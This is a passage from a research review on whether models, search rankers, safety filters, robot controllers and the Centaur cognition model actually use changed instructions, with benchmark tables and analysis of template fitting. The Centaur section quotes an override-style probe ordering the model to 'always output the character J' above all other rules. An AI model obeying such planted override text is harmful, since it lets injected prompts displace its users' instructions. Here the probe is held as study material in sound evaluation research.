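| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |

*Percentages on PolicyShiftBench, from Song and colleagues.*

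GuardReasoner had a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, but it almost never judged both prompts in a pair correctly. Its accuracy was near 50 percent, so it must have given both prompts the same verdict in nearly every pair. By the same rough calculation, GPT-5.4 did so in a little under half of the pairs. The specialised filters did especially badly, which agrees with the DynaGuard result, but again nobody tested them before that training. A 7-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained on matched pairs scored 72.1 percent.

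Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5 4B from 4.4 to 17.8 percent. It also increased the time per decision from 0.09 to 20 seconds, which is too slow for many filters.

A model can score low because it missed something in the image, even if it used the policy correctly. If it overlooks a small logo or a line of personal data, it will call the image safe under both policies. Many models did worse on privacy, brands and regulated goods than on nudity and violence, which are easier to see. Asking each model what the image showed would have separated failures to see the content from failures to apply the policy.

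### Search requests with the condition reversed

A search model can respond partially to an instruction by moving a document a few places up or down the results. *Beyond Content Relevance* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with the InfoSearch benchmark, which combines 600 queries with conditions on a document's audience, keywords, format, language, length or source. A model ranks the documents three times for each condition: with the query alone, with an instruction to find documents that meet the condition, and with an instruction to avoid them. For example, a user might want an answer from a blog post, or from anything except a blog post.

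One target document for each condition answers the query and meets the condition. Let *R* be its position in the results, where 1 is the top, and *S* the relevance score that the model gives it. The model passes only if

$$R_{\text{meet}}<R_{\text{query}}<R_{\text{avoid}}\quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{meet}}>S_{\text{query}}>S_{\text{avoid}}$$

The Strict Instruction Compliance Ratio is the share of cases that pass. The table shows this ratio and the average position of the target document.

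| Model | Query alone | Told to meet the condition | Told to avoid it | Strict compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| GritLM | 14.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| RankZephyr | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 19.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 32.1 |

E5-Mistral and GritLM are embedding models, which turn the query and each document into vectors and compare them. On average, both ranked the target document higher even when the instruction was to avoid documents like it. The instruction clearly affected the rankings, but probably through the words describing the condition rather than the negation. For example, asking for anything except a blog post can make blog posts rank higher.

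The other four models in the table reorder a list of candidates found by E5-Mistral, and they moved the target document in the right direction both times. The ranking method made a large difference. Mistral 7B passed in 22.0 percent of cases when it received all the candidates together and wrote out an order, in 8.1 percent when it judged each document separately, and in none when Zhou and colleagues used it as an embedding model. A score on this benchmark therefore depends on the ranking method as much as on the model. Some conditions were also harder than others. GPT-4o passed in 60.6 percent of cases for keywords and 55.5 percent for language, but only 10.3 percent for length.

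RankZephyr's developers made it by fine-tuning Zephyr, a broadly tuned model, to rank documents, which allows a rare comparison before and after narrow training. Strict compliance rose from 8.7 to 10.5 percent overall. It rose from 27.5 to 42.5 percent for keywords but fell from 8.0 to 1.0 percent for format and from 10.5 to 5.5 percent for language. RankZephyr could also make several passes over the list, so its training may not explain all of the difference.

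The strict ratio underestimates good search models. If the target document already ranks first for the query alone, it cannot move up, so the model fails however well it follows the instructions. This probably affected GPT-4o most, because it ranked the target document 2.6 on average before receiving any instruction.

Zhou and colleagues also define a graded score, WISE, which rewards a model when the target document moves correctly, or stays in place after the positive instruction, and penalises it otherwise. GPT-4o had the highest average, 33.5, while every embedding model scored below zero. The stated aim is to give larger rewards for larger improvements, but the formula usually does the reverse. A rise from third place to second earns about 0.67, while a rise from 18th to second earns about 0.57. The sign of a WISE score is informative, but small differences between models are not. All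 the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current search systems.

### Requests that go against training habits

Some instructions conflict with habits that a model acquired from its fine-tuning as a whole, such as writing tidy lists and giving correct answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions with such instructions, half in English and half the same questions in Chinese. There are eight types of question, written to oppose common features of fine-tuning data. The table gives English scores for two versions of the same Qwen model, one of which reasons before it answers, and for OpenAI's o3, which had the highest overall score.

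| Type of question | Number of questions | Qwen3 235B Instruct | Qwen3 235B Thinking | o3 (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | 34.8 | 5.9 | 56.7 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | 35.7 | 56.6 | 88.4 |
| Code without comments | 198 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | 21.9 | 58.4 | 78.9 |
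| Instructional induction | 154 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | 59.3 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | 51.9 | 68.5 | 82.1 |
| Overall | 1,012 | 40.3 | 54.2 | 75.7 |

*Number of questions covers both languages.*

The question types set quite different tasks. For a formatting question, the model might have to give ten pieces of advice without using separate paragraphs or a list. For a question about textual flaws, it might have to include one typing error in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. For a question about deliberately incorrect answers, it might have to get exactly five of ten easy questions right.

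Question correction pairs an ordinary instruction with a faulty question. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total output over 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out the mistake, although the model isn't told to look for one. Low scores on these questions show that a model failed to challenge a faulty question, which is different from failing to follow an instruction.

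Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is important for such requests. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did better overall and much better on formatting and deliberate errors. But it did worse on three of the eight types, including question correction, where it scored 5.9 percent against 34.8 percent.

Models that follow ordinary instructions well do not always score well on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3 235B Instruct ranked fifth among the models compared on IFEval, an established test of instructions such as length limits, but fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. The researchers attribute such results to habits from supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test any model before and after that training or pair each question with a conventional version. They therefore cannot tell whether a model that fails to produce exactly five wrong answers does so because it tends to avoid false statements or because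 it miscounts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on questions of this type in English and 26.2 percent in Chinese, so the language of the prompt can also affect the result.

A language model graded the responses. It agreed with human verdicts 98 percent of the time after the researchers chose a suitable judge and prompt for each type. The scores are from September 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

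### Robots and uninformative commands

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a command in words and controls a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, train it on recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on particular tasks. Many researchers test the fine-tuned model on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a wine bottle on top of a cabinet.

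Two benchmarks from 2025 changed these commands: LIBERO-Plus replaced the goal in some, and LIBERO-PRO corrupted some. As summarised in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LIBERO-Plus showed that models often ignored the command and did whatever was most likely in the scene, while LIBERO-PRO showed that they relied on memorised routines. Replacing the goal is the better test of over-insensitivity.

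Zhan and colleagues tested two models, π0 and π0.5, after fine-tuning them on LIBERO. In one test they replaced every command with "Do something", but still counted a trial as successful only if the robot completed the original task.

| Command | π0 success (%) | π0.5 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.15 | 95.15 |
| Paraphrased | 91.30 | 95.45 |
| Words in random order | 89.35 | 95.20 |
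| Blank | 25.20 | 50.05 |
| "Do something" | 26.25 | 46.90 |

The drops in the last two rows show that both models used the words of the command. They barely used word order, which may not matter when a few nouns can identify a familiar task. Still, π0.5 completed the original task almost half the time without being told what it was. It must have inferred the task from the scene, which is possible when a particular arrangement of objects usually went with one task in training.

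Falling back on the usual task is a reasonable response to "Do something", as it is to other uninformative instructions. The test shows how much a robot can do from the scene alone, but not whether it would follow a command to do something different. Zhan and colleagues designed a method to make the robot rely more on language, and it raised π0's success under "Do something" from 26.25 to 62.50 percent. They count the increase as greater robustness, but it could equally mean that the robot fell back on the usual task more often. Elsewhere they warn that the method may make a robot hesitate when a command is vague, which is hard to reconcile with the higher success rate.

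Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a replaced goal. They left two tasks out of π0.5's fine-tuning data, but the objects used in them still appeared in other tasks. After 100 steps of further training on demonstrations of the two missing tasks, the robot succeeded in 31 percent of trials, with most of the successes on one task. After 1,000 steps, it succeeded in 91 percent. A robot with little practice at a new task may fail because it repeats an old routine or because it has not learned the necessary movements, and the success rate alone does not show which.

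### Three reasons why an answer stays the same

A failure in any of these applications has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have used the change in the instruction. It may have used the change, but a habit from training may have outweighed it. Or the new task may have been too difficult.

The model's probabilities can help separate the first two. Suppose a judge gives "not met" a probability of 0.95 under the original criterion. If the probability stays at 0.95 after the criterion is reversed, the reversal had no effect. If it falls to 0.60, the verdict is the same, but the judge has clearly responded to the new criterion. Most of the studies above report only final answers, which would be identical in the two cases. The search results are more informative because rankings can shift gradually. They suggest a mixture of the two, in which the embedding models responded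 to the words for the condition but not to the negation.

Habit is the most likely explanation when a model can do the new task but returns to the old one. This probably applies to the models in Webson and colleagues' experiment that disregarded misleading instructions which people usually followed, and to the narrowly fine-tuned models that kept their old action words in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models made the correct change more often when they reasoned before answering in the rule-removal test, PolicyShiftBench and several types of question in Inverse IFEval. This would be expected if the models had the relevant information but tended to follow habit when they answered quickly. But reasoning also helps with difficult tasks, so the gains fit the third explanation too.

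Difficulty could plausibly explain the HealthBench judge's results, since it often failed to recognise whether an answer met even the original criterion. It is a less convincing explanation for the renumbered scales, where the judges had already rated the same texts and only needed to write a different number. The deleted safety rules fall in between, because a filter has to notice that no remaining rule covers the message. That is harder than finding a rule that does, and nothing in the prompt points out the missing rule. DynaGuard's low rate could therefore reflect either a habit of flagging certain messages whenever rules are present or trouble checking a long list. One test would be to give it the same messages with a single rule that plainly does not apply. Checking would then be easy, so if DynaGuard still called the messages unsafe, habit would be the better explanation.

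## The dispute over Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments

It is especially hard to tell whether a model used its instructions if it was trained to predict what people will do. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), and say that it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Critics removed or contradicted its instructions and found that it still predicted people's choices well. They concluded that it did not understand instructions, but their results support only a narrower conclusion.

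### What Centaur learned to predict

Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary language to create Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each prompt covers one participant's whole session. It opens with the participant's instruction, for example to choose repeatedly between two slot machines and win as many points as possible. It then lists what the participant saw on each trial, which key they pressed and, in many experiments, what they won.

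They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had no instruction tuning, on this text. The loss counted only the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict the next choice from everything before it. As in instruction tuning, the instructions varied widely, but the reference answers were what people did, whether or not it followed the instructions.

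Centaur's average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.44 for participants left out of the training data. Llama without the fine-tuning scored 0.58, and specialised cognitive models, which are sets of equations for particular kinds of task, scored 0.56. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models.

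Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in Psych-101. In the two-step task, a participant's first choice affects which options come next. The versions in the training data involved spaceships travelling to planets, and Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets. It scored 0.51, where lower is better, against 0.63 for untuned Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model. It also beat untuned Llama on a slot-machine task with three options and on a set of logic problems.

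The magic-carpet result is good evidence that Centaur had not merely memorised the spaceship story. But as a test of how Centaur responds to instructions, it has the same limitation as rewording, because the new story did not change the structure of the task.

### Removing and replacing the instruction

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed most of the information about the task and left the participant's earlier choices. In a judgement task, for example, they deleted the cues participants had to judge. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models. For other tasks, they kept the task information and removed the earlier choices, and Centaur underperformed. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in each person's successive choices.

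Xie and Zhu had left part of the instruction in place, so Centaur might have worked out the task from that part and the trial record. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made more drastic edits to the four tasks on which Centaur had the largest lead over the cognitive models. In one condition they deleted the whole instruction, and in another they deleted everything except the choices. In the third they replaced the instruction with an order that began "You must always output the character J". They wrote that this order overrode all other rules and applied wherever the symbol before each choice appeared, so a model that obeyed it would output J every time.

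| Prompt | What remained | Tasks on which Centaur beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instruction and trial record | 4 of 4 |
| Instruction removed | Trial record | 4 of 4 |
| Instruction replaced | Order to output J, and trial record | 4 of 4 |
| Choices only | The participant's choices | 2 of 4 |

*Results from Liu and Ding.*

All three edits made Centaur's predictions significantly worse on all four tasks. With the instruction removed or replaced, Centaur outperformed untuned Llama, which was given the original prompts, on only two of the four. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur remained sensitive to context, and suggest that the original prompts may have helped because they resembled the training data. They nevertheless conclude that Centaur "does not truly understand instructions in cognitive tasks" and relies on superficial statistical cues.

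### Does it follow that Centaur does not understand instructions?

Their argument depends on three premises:

1. A model that understood its instructions would predict choices at about chance level without them, and would always output J when ordered to.
2. Centaur's lead over the cognitive models shows that it did neither.
3. The results on these four tasks hold for Centaur in general.

The expectation of chance-level performance is too strict, because the trial record can reveal the task. In the gardening task, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. A typical entry gives the tree's leafiness and branchiness, names the garden, and reports that the participant pressed J and got 0 points but would have got 50 by planting the tree. A reader could infer from a few such entries that J rejects a tree and that the aim is to earn points. People can also fall back on a default task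 when an instruction is uninformative. The choices-only condition rules out this explanation, but Centaur beat the cognitive models on only two tasks in that condition.

The order to output J has a different problem, because Centaur was trained to predict a participant's choices and the prompt still listed that participant's real choices after the order. If the participant had pressed the other key on half of the trials, a reader who understood the order would conclude that the participant was not following it, and would not predict J every time. There is no evidence that Centaur took the earlier choices into account in this way, but the test cannot distinguish doing so from ignoring the order. Centaur's prediction of the first choice would be more informative, because at that point the prompt contains no earlier choices that contradict the order.

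Comparing Centaur with cognitive models is also a poor way to measure whether it favoured the letter J. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a new run of Centaur on the same four tasks, so its scores can be compared with random guessing.

| Task | Random guessing | Cognitive model | Centaur, original prompt | Centaur, no instruction | Centaur, choices and list of permitted answers |
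|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Bandit with 30 options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |

*Average negative log-likelihoods from Oh and Gobet, who took the cognitive models' scores from Binz and colleagues. Lower is better.*

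In the gardening task, the cognitive model did worse than guessing. Centaur could therefore beat it when given only the choices and permitted answers, even though Centaur's own predictions were then no better than guessing.

A model could even favour J on every trial and still beat this baseline. If people pressed J on half of the gardening trials and a model always gave J a probability of 0.75, the model would score 0.84, better than the cognitive model's 0.91. Yet it would output J every time if it always chose the most probable key.

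In the judgement task, the permitted answers were nine numbers and did not include J. If Centaur had given J half of the probability on every trial and otherwise predicted as before, its score would have risen by 0.69, from 1.14 to 1.83, which is still lower, and so better, than the cognitive model's 1.92. These cases are invented and do not estimate what Centaur did, but they show that a test of obedience should report the probability of J before and after the instruction. Liu and Ding reported only how well Centaur predicted the human choices.

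The significant losses show that Centaur's predictions depended partly on the original instruction, but an unfamiliar prompt could have disrupted them even if the model did not use the instruction's meaning. Four tasks is also a small sample, particularly because Liu and Ding chose the ones on which Centaur had the largest lead.

Their experiment does show that Centaur can predict choices well without a proper instruction, so good predictions on these tasks are not evidence that it understands one. The result is also what we would expect if Centaur had learned to predict from a fixed layout of trials and choices. To show that Centaur cannot use an instruction, an experiment would need cases where changing the instruction changes people's choices and Centaur fails to predict the change. Centaur is meant to predict what people do, so such a test needs data from people who received each instruction.

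### What happens when other parts of the prompt are removed

Oh and Gobet examined many more tasks. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments. They compared the original prompt with three reduced versions:

- **No instruction:** the full trial record remained.
- **Content masked:** they cut the instruction to a list of permitted answers and replaced what participants saw and won with placeholders such as "some points". The layout and the choices remained.
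- **History only:** only the permitted answers and the participant's choices remained.

To compare experiments with different numbers of options, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each edit:

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{edited}}}{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *k* is the number of options, NLL is the average negative log-likelihood, and ln *k* is the NLL for guessing at random. The retention *R* is 1 if the edit leaves the model's NLL unchanged, 0 if the model only matches guessing after the edit, and negative if it does worse than guessing. For Centaur on the reinforcement learning task, removing the instruction gives *R* = (1.10 − 0.66) / (1.10 − 0.57) = 0.83.

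Average retention was 0.84 without the instruction, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with history only. If the models had relied on past choices alone, retention would have stayed near 1 in all three conditions. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend mainly on what participants saw and what happened after they chose. They agree with Liu and Ding that removing the instruction usually reduces performance only slightly.

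The averages combine very different results across experiments. With history only, the models did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments, so past choices often helped, but a few very low values pulled the average below zero. In one learning task, for instance, Centaur scored 0.50 with the full prompt and 2.01 with history only, while guessing scores 0.69. Its retention was therefore about −7, which alone lowers an average over 27 experiments by about 0.26. The instruction also mattered much more in some tasks than in others. When Oh and Gobet removed it from a task about navigating a virtual subway, Centaur retained only a third of its advantage over guessing.

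Even without information about a trial, a model could score zero by spreading its probability evenly across the options. A negative score therefore means that its predictions were confidently wrong. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may have treated a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value. In two experiments, the models predicted better when the whole trial description was missing than when it contained placeholders, so the masked prompts seem to have misled the models as well as depriving them of information.

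Oh and Gobet attribute 12.5 percent of the total loss to the instruction, 75.7 percent to the content of the trials and 11.7 percent to the trial layout. These shares depend on the order of removal, and Oh and Gobet deleted the instruction first, when the model could still infer the task from the trial record. If they had masked the record first, the instruction's share might have been larger.

In another experiment, shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task where each trial was independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that treated every record as a sequence of habits would probably have been sensitive to order in both tasks. However, both tasks were in the training data, so the models may have learned separately for each one whether order matters.

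The main experiments used smaller models than Centaur, but Oh and Gobet also gave Centaur the same reduced prompts. Its average retention, calculated from its scores, was similar, at roughly 0.9 without the instruction and −0.3 with history only. A more important limitation is that they never replaced an instruction with a different or opposite one. Their results are strong evidence that the models do not rely on past choices alone, but they do not show whether Centaur would respond correctly to a new request.

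### Predicting choices and simulating participants

A model that predicts a person's next choice can reasonably use their past choices, since someone who has avoided risky bets will probably avoid the next one too. Relying on past choices becomes a problem when a psychologist wants to simulate an experiment that nobody has run yet, because there are none to use. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two uses of a model and point out that it can accurately predict the next response from a person's earlier ones and still behave implausibly when it has to produce a whole sequence itself.

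In two experiments, Binz and colleagues also tested how well Centaur predicted each choice without seeing the earlier ones. It only matched the cognitive models and reached about half of the estimated noise ceiling, the best score that the randomness in people's choices should allow. With the full record, it had exceeded that estimate. This supports Xie and Zhu's claim that much of Centaur's advantage comes from seeing past choices.

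Centaur also generated whole sessions in three tasks, with its own choices fed back into the prompt. In one slot-machine task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Centaur can therefore produce plausible behaviour without a record of a person's earlier choices, at least in a familiar kind of task. These simulations did not test whether its behaviour would change appropriately under a new instruction.

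Other critics object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind at all. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that similar outputs do not imply similar mental processes. They gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A model can therefore predict choices on this task well without being trained on human choices, let alone having a human-like mechanism. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when given simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. That is a problem for a simulated participant, but it does not by itself show that Centaur ignores instructions, because a model could also behave implausibly by following an absurd instruction more faithfully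 than any person would.

Liu and Ding's replacement instruction was to output J, and they measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, correct or not. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly describes the instruction as "Please choose option A" and says that Centaur continued to choose the correct answers. Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider research programme but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof. His assessment is fair for the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment described in words, since a new experiment may differ from familiar ones only in its instruction.

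## Why training on one fixed template produces both errors

Centaur learned from many different instructions, but developers often fine-tune a model on a single task with a single instruction. The training data then contain no examples of how to respond to any other instruction. Depending on the model and the task, it may ignore a change in the instruction's meaning or fail when only the wording has changed.

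### What the training loss leaves undecided

Let *I*₀ be the instruction in every training example. For one-token answers, the usual fine-tuning loss becomes

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{examples}}\log P(a\mid I_0,x)$$

This formula contains no instruction other than *I*₀, so two models that give the same probabilities under *I*₀ have the same loss, however differently they behave under other instructions.

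Suppose several models have learned the yes-or-no relevance task perfectly under *I*₀. There are four ways they could answer under a second instruction, *I*₁.

| Answers under *I*₁ (relevant passage, irrelevant passage) | If *I*₁ is a rewording | If *I*₁ is a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | Both right | Both wrong (over-insensitive) |
| No, yes | Both wrong (over-sensitive) | Both right |
| Yes, yes | One wrong (over-sensitive) | One wrong (over-insensitive) |
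| No, no | One wrong (over-sensitive) | One wrong (over-insensitive) |

All four models have the same training loss, and a million more examples under *I*₀ would not separate them.

Something else must decide which model training produces. A model uses many of the same weights under every instruction, so training under *I*₀ also changes its behaviour under *I*₁. A very small invented model shows how. Let the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no", be

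$$z=s\,(a+c\,b\,m)$$

Here *s* is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one. The weight *a* is on a direct link from the passage to the answer, and the weight *b* is on a second link that also depends on the instruction. The variable *m* is 1 under *I*₀, −1 under a reversal, and 0 under a rewording that the model does not recognise. The constant *c* sets how strongly the second link affects the answer. Training under *I*₀ changes *b* by *c* times the change in *a*, because *c* scales the effect of *b* on the loss.

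Start with *a* = 0 and *cb* = 1, and train until *a* + *cb* = 6.

| | Training instruction | Unrecognised rewording | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| After training, *c* = ½ | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| After training, *c* = 3 | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

*Probability of the right answer in the invented model.*

The two trained models have the same loss but make opposite errors. With *c* = ½, training mostly strengthens the direct link, and the model can no longer follow the reversed instruction. With *c* = 3, training mostly strengthens the link that works only when the instruction is familiar. If this model sampled its answers, it would get more than a third wrong when the instruction is reworded.

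The response to the reversal also depends on the length of training and the starting model. With *c* = ½, the model favours the right answer under the reversal until its probability of being right under *I*₀ reaches about 0.94. Further training improves the training score slightly but makes the model favour the wrong answer under the reversal. If *cb* had started at 5 instead of 1, the same training target would have left the probability of a right answer under the reversal at 0.99.

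Real models have billions of weights that don't divide cleanly into two links. The example shows only that when the training data fit more than one behavior, the starting point, the length of training and the ease of using the instruction can determine which one the model learns.

### Instructions that the input gives away

The same gap can exist when the training instructions vary. If a model can guess the instruction from the input, it can reach the same loss by using its guess and ignoring the real one. Research on robots has made this argument precise. *LangForce* (2026) uses an inequality that, in the notation used here, is

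$$\text{MI}(a;I\mid x)=H(I\mid x)-H(I\mid a,x)\le H(I\mid x)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the action *a* and the instruction *I* given the input *x*, or how much knowing one tells you about the other once you know the input. *H*(*I* | *x*) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the input. If each input in the training data appears with only one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and the instruction doesn't help predict the action once the input is known. A single fixed instruction is the extreme case, because it can be predicted even without the input.

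*Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) applies the idea to a robot in the middle of a task. Once the robot is moving towards an object, its position is enough to infer the command it was given. The paper proves that, from that point on, a controller that infers the command from the robot's position has exactly the same training loss as one that uses the command itself. If the user then asked for a different object, a robot with the first kind of controller would keep moving towards the original one.

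*LangForce* concludes that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction. Training on the data cannot create that dependence, but a pretrained model may already have it, and the loss does not penalise it. *Escaping the instruction blackhole* adds that ignoring a redundant input is the simplest solution. That is a plausible reason to expect a model to ignore the instruction, but it is an assumption separate from the proof.

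Robot experiments fit this argument. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), removing the instruction raised the success rate by about 2.7 points on a benchmark where the task was clear from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share a scene, a controller effectively picked a goal at random without instructions and succeeded every time with them.

Broad instruction tuning can have the same weakness within each task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* defines single-template instruction tuning as training on many datasets with one template for each. If film reviews always come with a request to judge sentiment, a model can learn to judge the sentiment of anything that looks like a film review. Unless similar inputs come with different requests, the variety of tasks doesn't teach the model that instructions matter.

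### Puzzles with new action names and card values

The most direct tests of this argument began as a reply to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one rule and tested it under another. In a navigation task, the model was trained to give compass directions such as "north" and tested on relative ones such as "left". The share of correct steps under the new rule fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent after further supervised fine-tuning but rose to 91.8 percent after reinforcement learning. In a card game, success under a new rule fell from 11.5 to 3.4 percent with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 15.0 percent with reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues concluded that models tend to memorise their training data under supervised fine-tuning but learn rules that carry over to new cases under reinforcement learning.

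Lin and colleagues suspected that the fixed prompt caused much of this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two tasks. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training set had 3,981 board positions, each paired with a correct move, all from six-by-six grids with one box. The moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right".

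After training, they renamed the moves in three ways. One prompt used the numbers 1 to 4, another used the letters A to D, and a third mixed symbols, with "\*" for up, "&" for down, "1" for left and "M" for right. The puzzles were as easy as before, and each prompt defined the new names.

The second task, General Points, is a version of Chu and colleagues' card game. The player has to combine four card values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. In the 10,000 training examples, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the main remappings, all three counted as 5 or all three counted as 7.

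To succeed under a remapping, a model must both solve the puzzle and follow the new rule, so Lin and colleagues also measured validity. A Sokoban answer was valid if it used one of the newly permitted symbols, even if the move was bad. A General Points answer was valid if it gave the face cards their new value and contained a legal formula. Validity started high and fell rapidly during training in three of the four combinations of model and task. The starting models could therefore use the new rules to some extent, and training removed that ability, as it did in the invented model with *c* = ½.

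Low validity doesn't show what the models did instead. To find out, Lin and colleagues gave the models the new instruction but scored their answers by the old one. In Sokoban, for example, the prompt asked for numbers, but only the original words moved the player. A confused model would fail this test, while a model that ignored the new instruction would do as well as it had in training.

| Training in Sokoban | Qwen: original names | Qwen: new names | Qwen: old meaning | Llama: original names | Llama: new names | Llama: old meaning |
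|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Answers only, varied names | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0 |
| Reasoning, fixed names | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.10–0.28 | 0 |

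*Success rates from Lin and colleagues. "New names" gives the range over the three remappings. "Old meaning" is success when the prompt gives new names but only the original ones count.*

After training with fixed names, Qwen scored 0.98 on the original format and zero on all three remappings. Counting answers that used the old names as correct raised its score on the remappings to 0.93. It could still solve the puzzle nearly as well as before but followed the instruction it had learned in training instead of the new one, which is a clear case of over-insensitivity.

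Lin and colleagues then changed only the instructions and the matching answers in the training data. Each example used four random words as the names of the moves and stated what each one meant. The board alone no longer determined the answer, so the model had to use the stated names to reduce its loss. Qwen's success on the unseen remappings rose to between 0.84 and 0.92, and its old-meaning score fell to zero. Since the loss function stayed the same, supervised fine-tuning as such cannot have caused the original failure. Qwen's success with the original names fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.91.

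These remappings all introduced new symbols. Lin and colleagues did not swap the old names so that "up" meant down, which would make the instruction directly conflict with the word's usual meaning. They also did not reword the instruction while keeping the names. Their Sokoban results show how a fixed template can cause over-insensitivity, but provide little evidence about over-sensitivity.

General Points gave a different result for one of the two models.

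| Training in General Points | Qwen: face cards as 10 | Qwen: as 5 or 7 | Qwen: old meaning | Llama: face cards as 10 | Llama: as 5 or 7 | Llama: old meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed values | 0.61 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Answers only, varied values | 0.78 | 0.70–0.71 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.72 | 0 |
| Reasoning, fixed values | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.91–0.93 | 0 |
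| Reasoning, varied values | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.83–0.87 | 0 |

*Success rates from Lin and colleagues.*

With fixed values, Llama again followed the old rule almost perfectly, but Qwen scored only 0.01 by the old meaning and kept about two-fifths of its original success under the new values. Both models had trained on the same data with the same instruction, so a fixed template does not guarantee template fitting. Qwen did show strong template fitting in Sokoban, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the starting model.

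Another General Points test shows why an old-meaning score is useful. When the face cards counted as 12, Qwen scored 0.09 after training with varied values, although its old-meaning score had been zero after that training. It had learned to read the rule, but its training had never included a card value above 10. Chu and colleagues' new rule made the face cards 11, 12 and 13, so their card-game result reflects both an unfamiliar rule and unfamiliar numbers. On that rule, Lin and colleagues' Qwen scored 0.07 after training with varied values and 0.86 after training on written-out reasoning with fixed values.

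### The form of the answers and the training method

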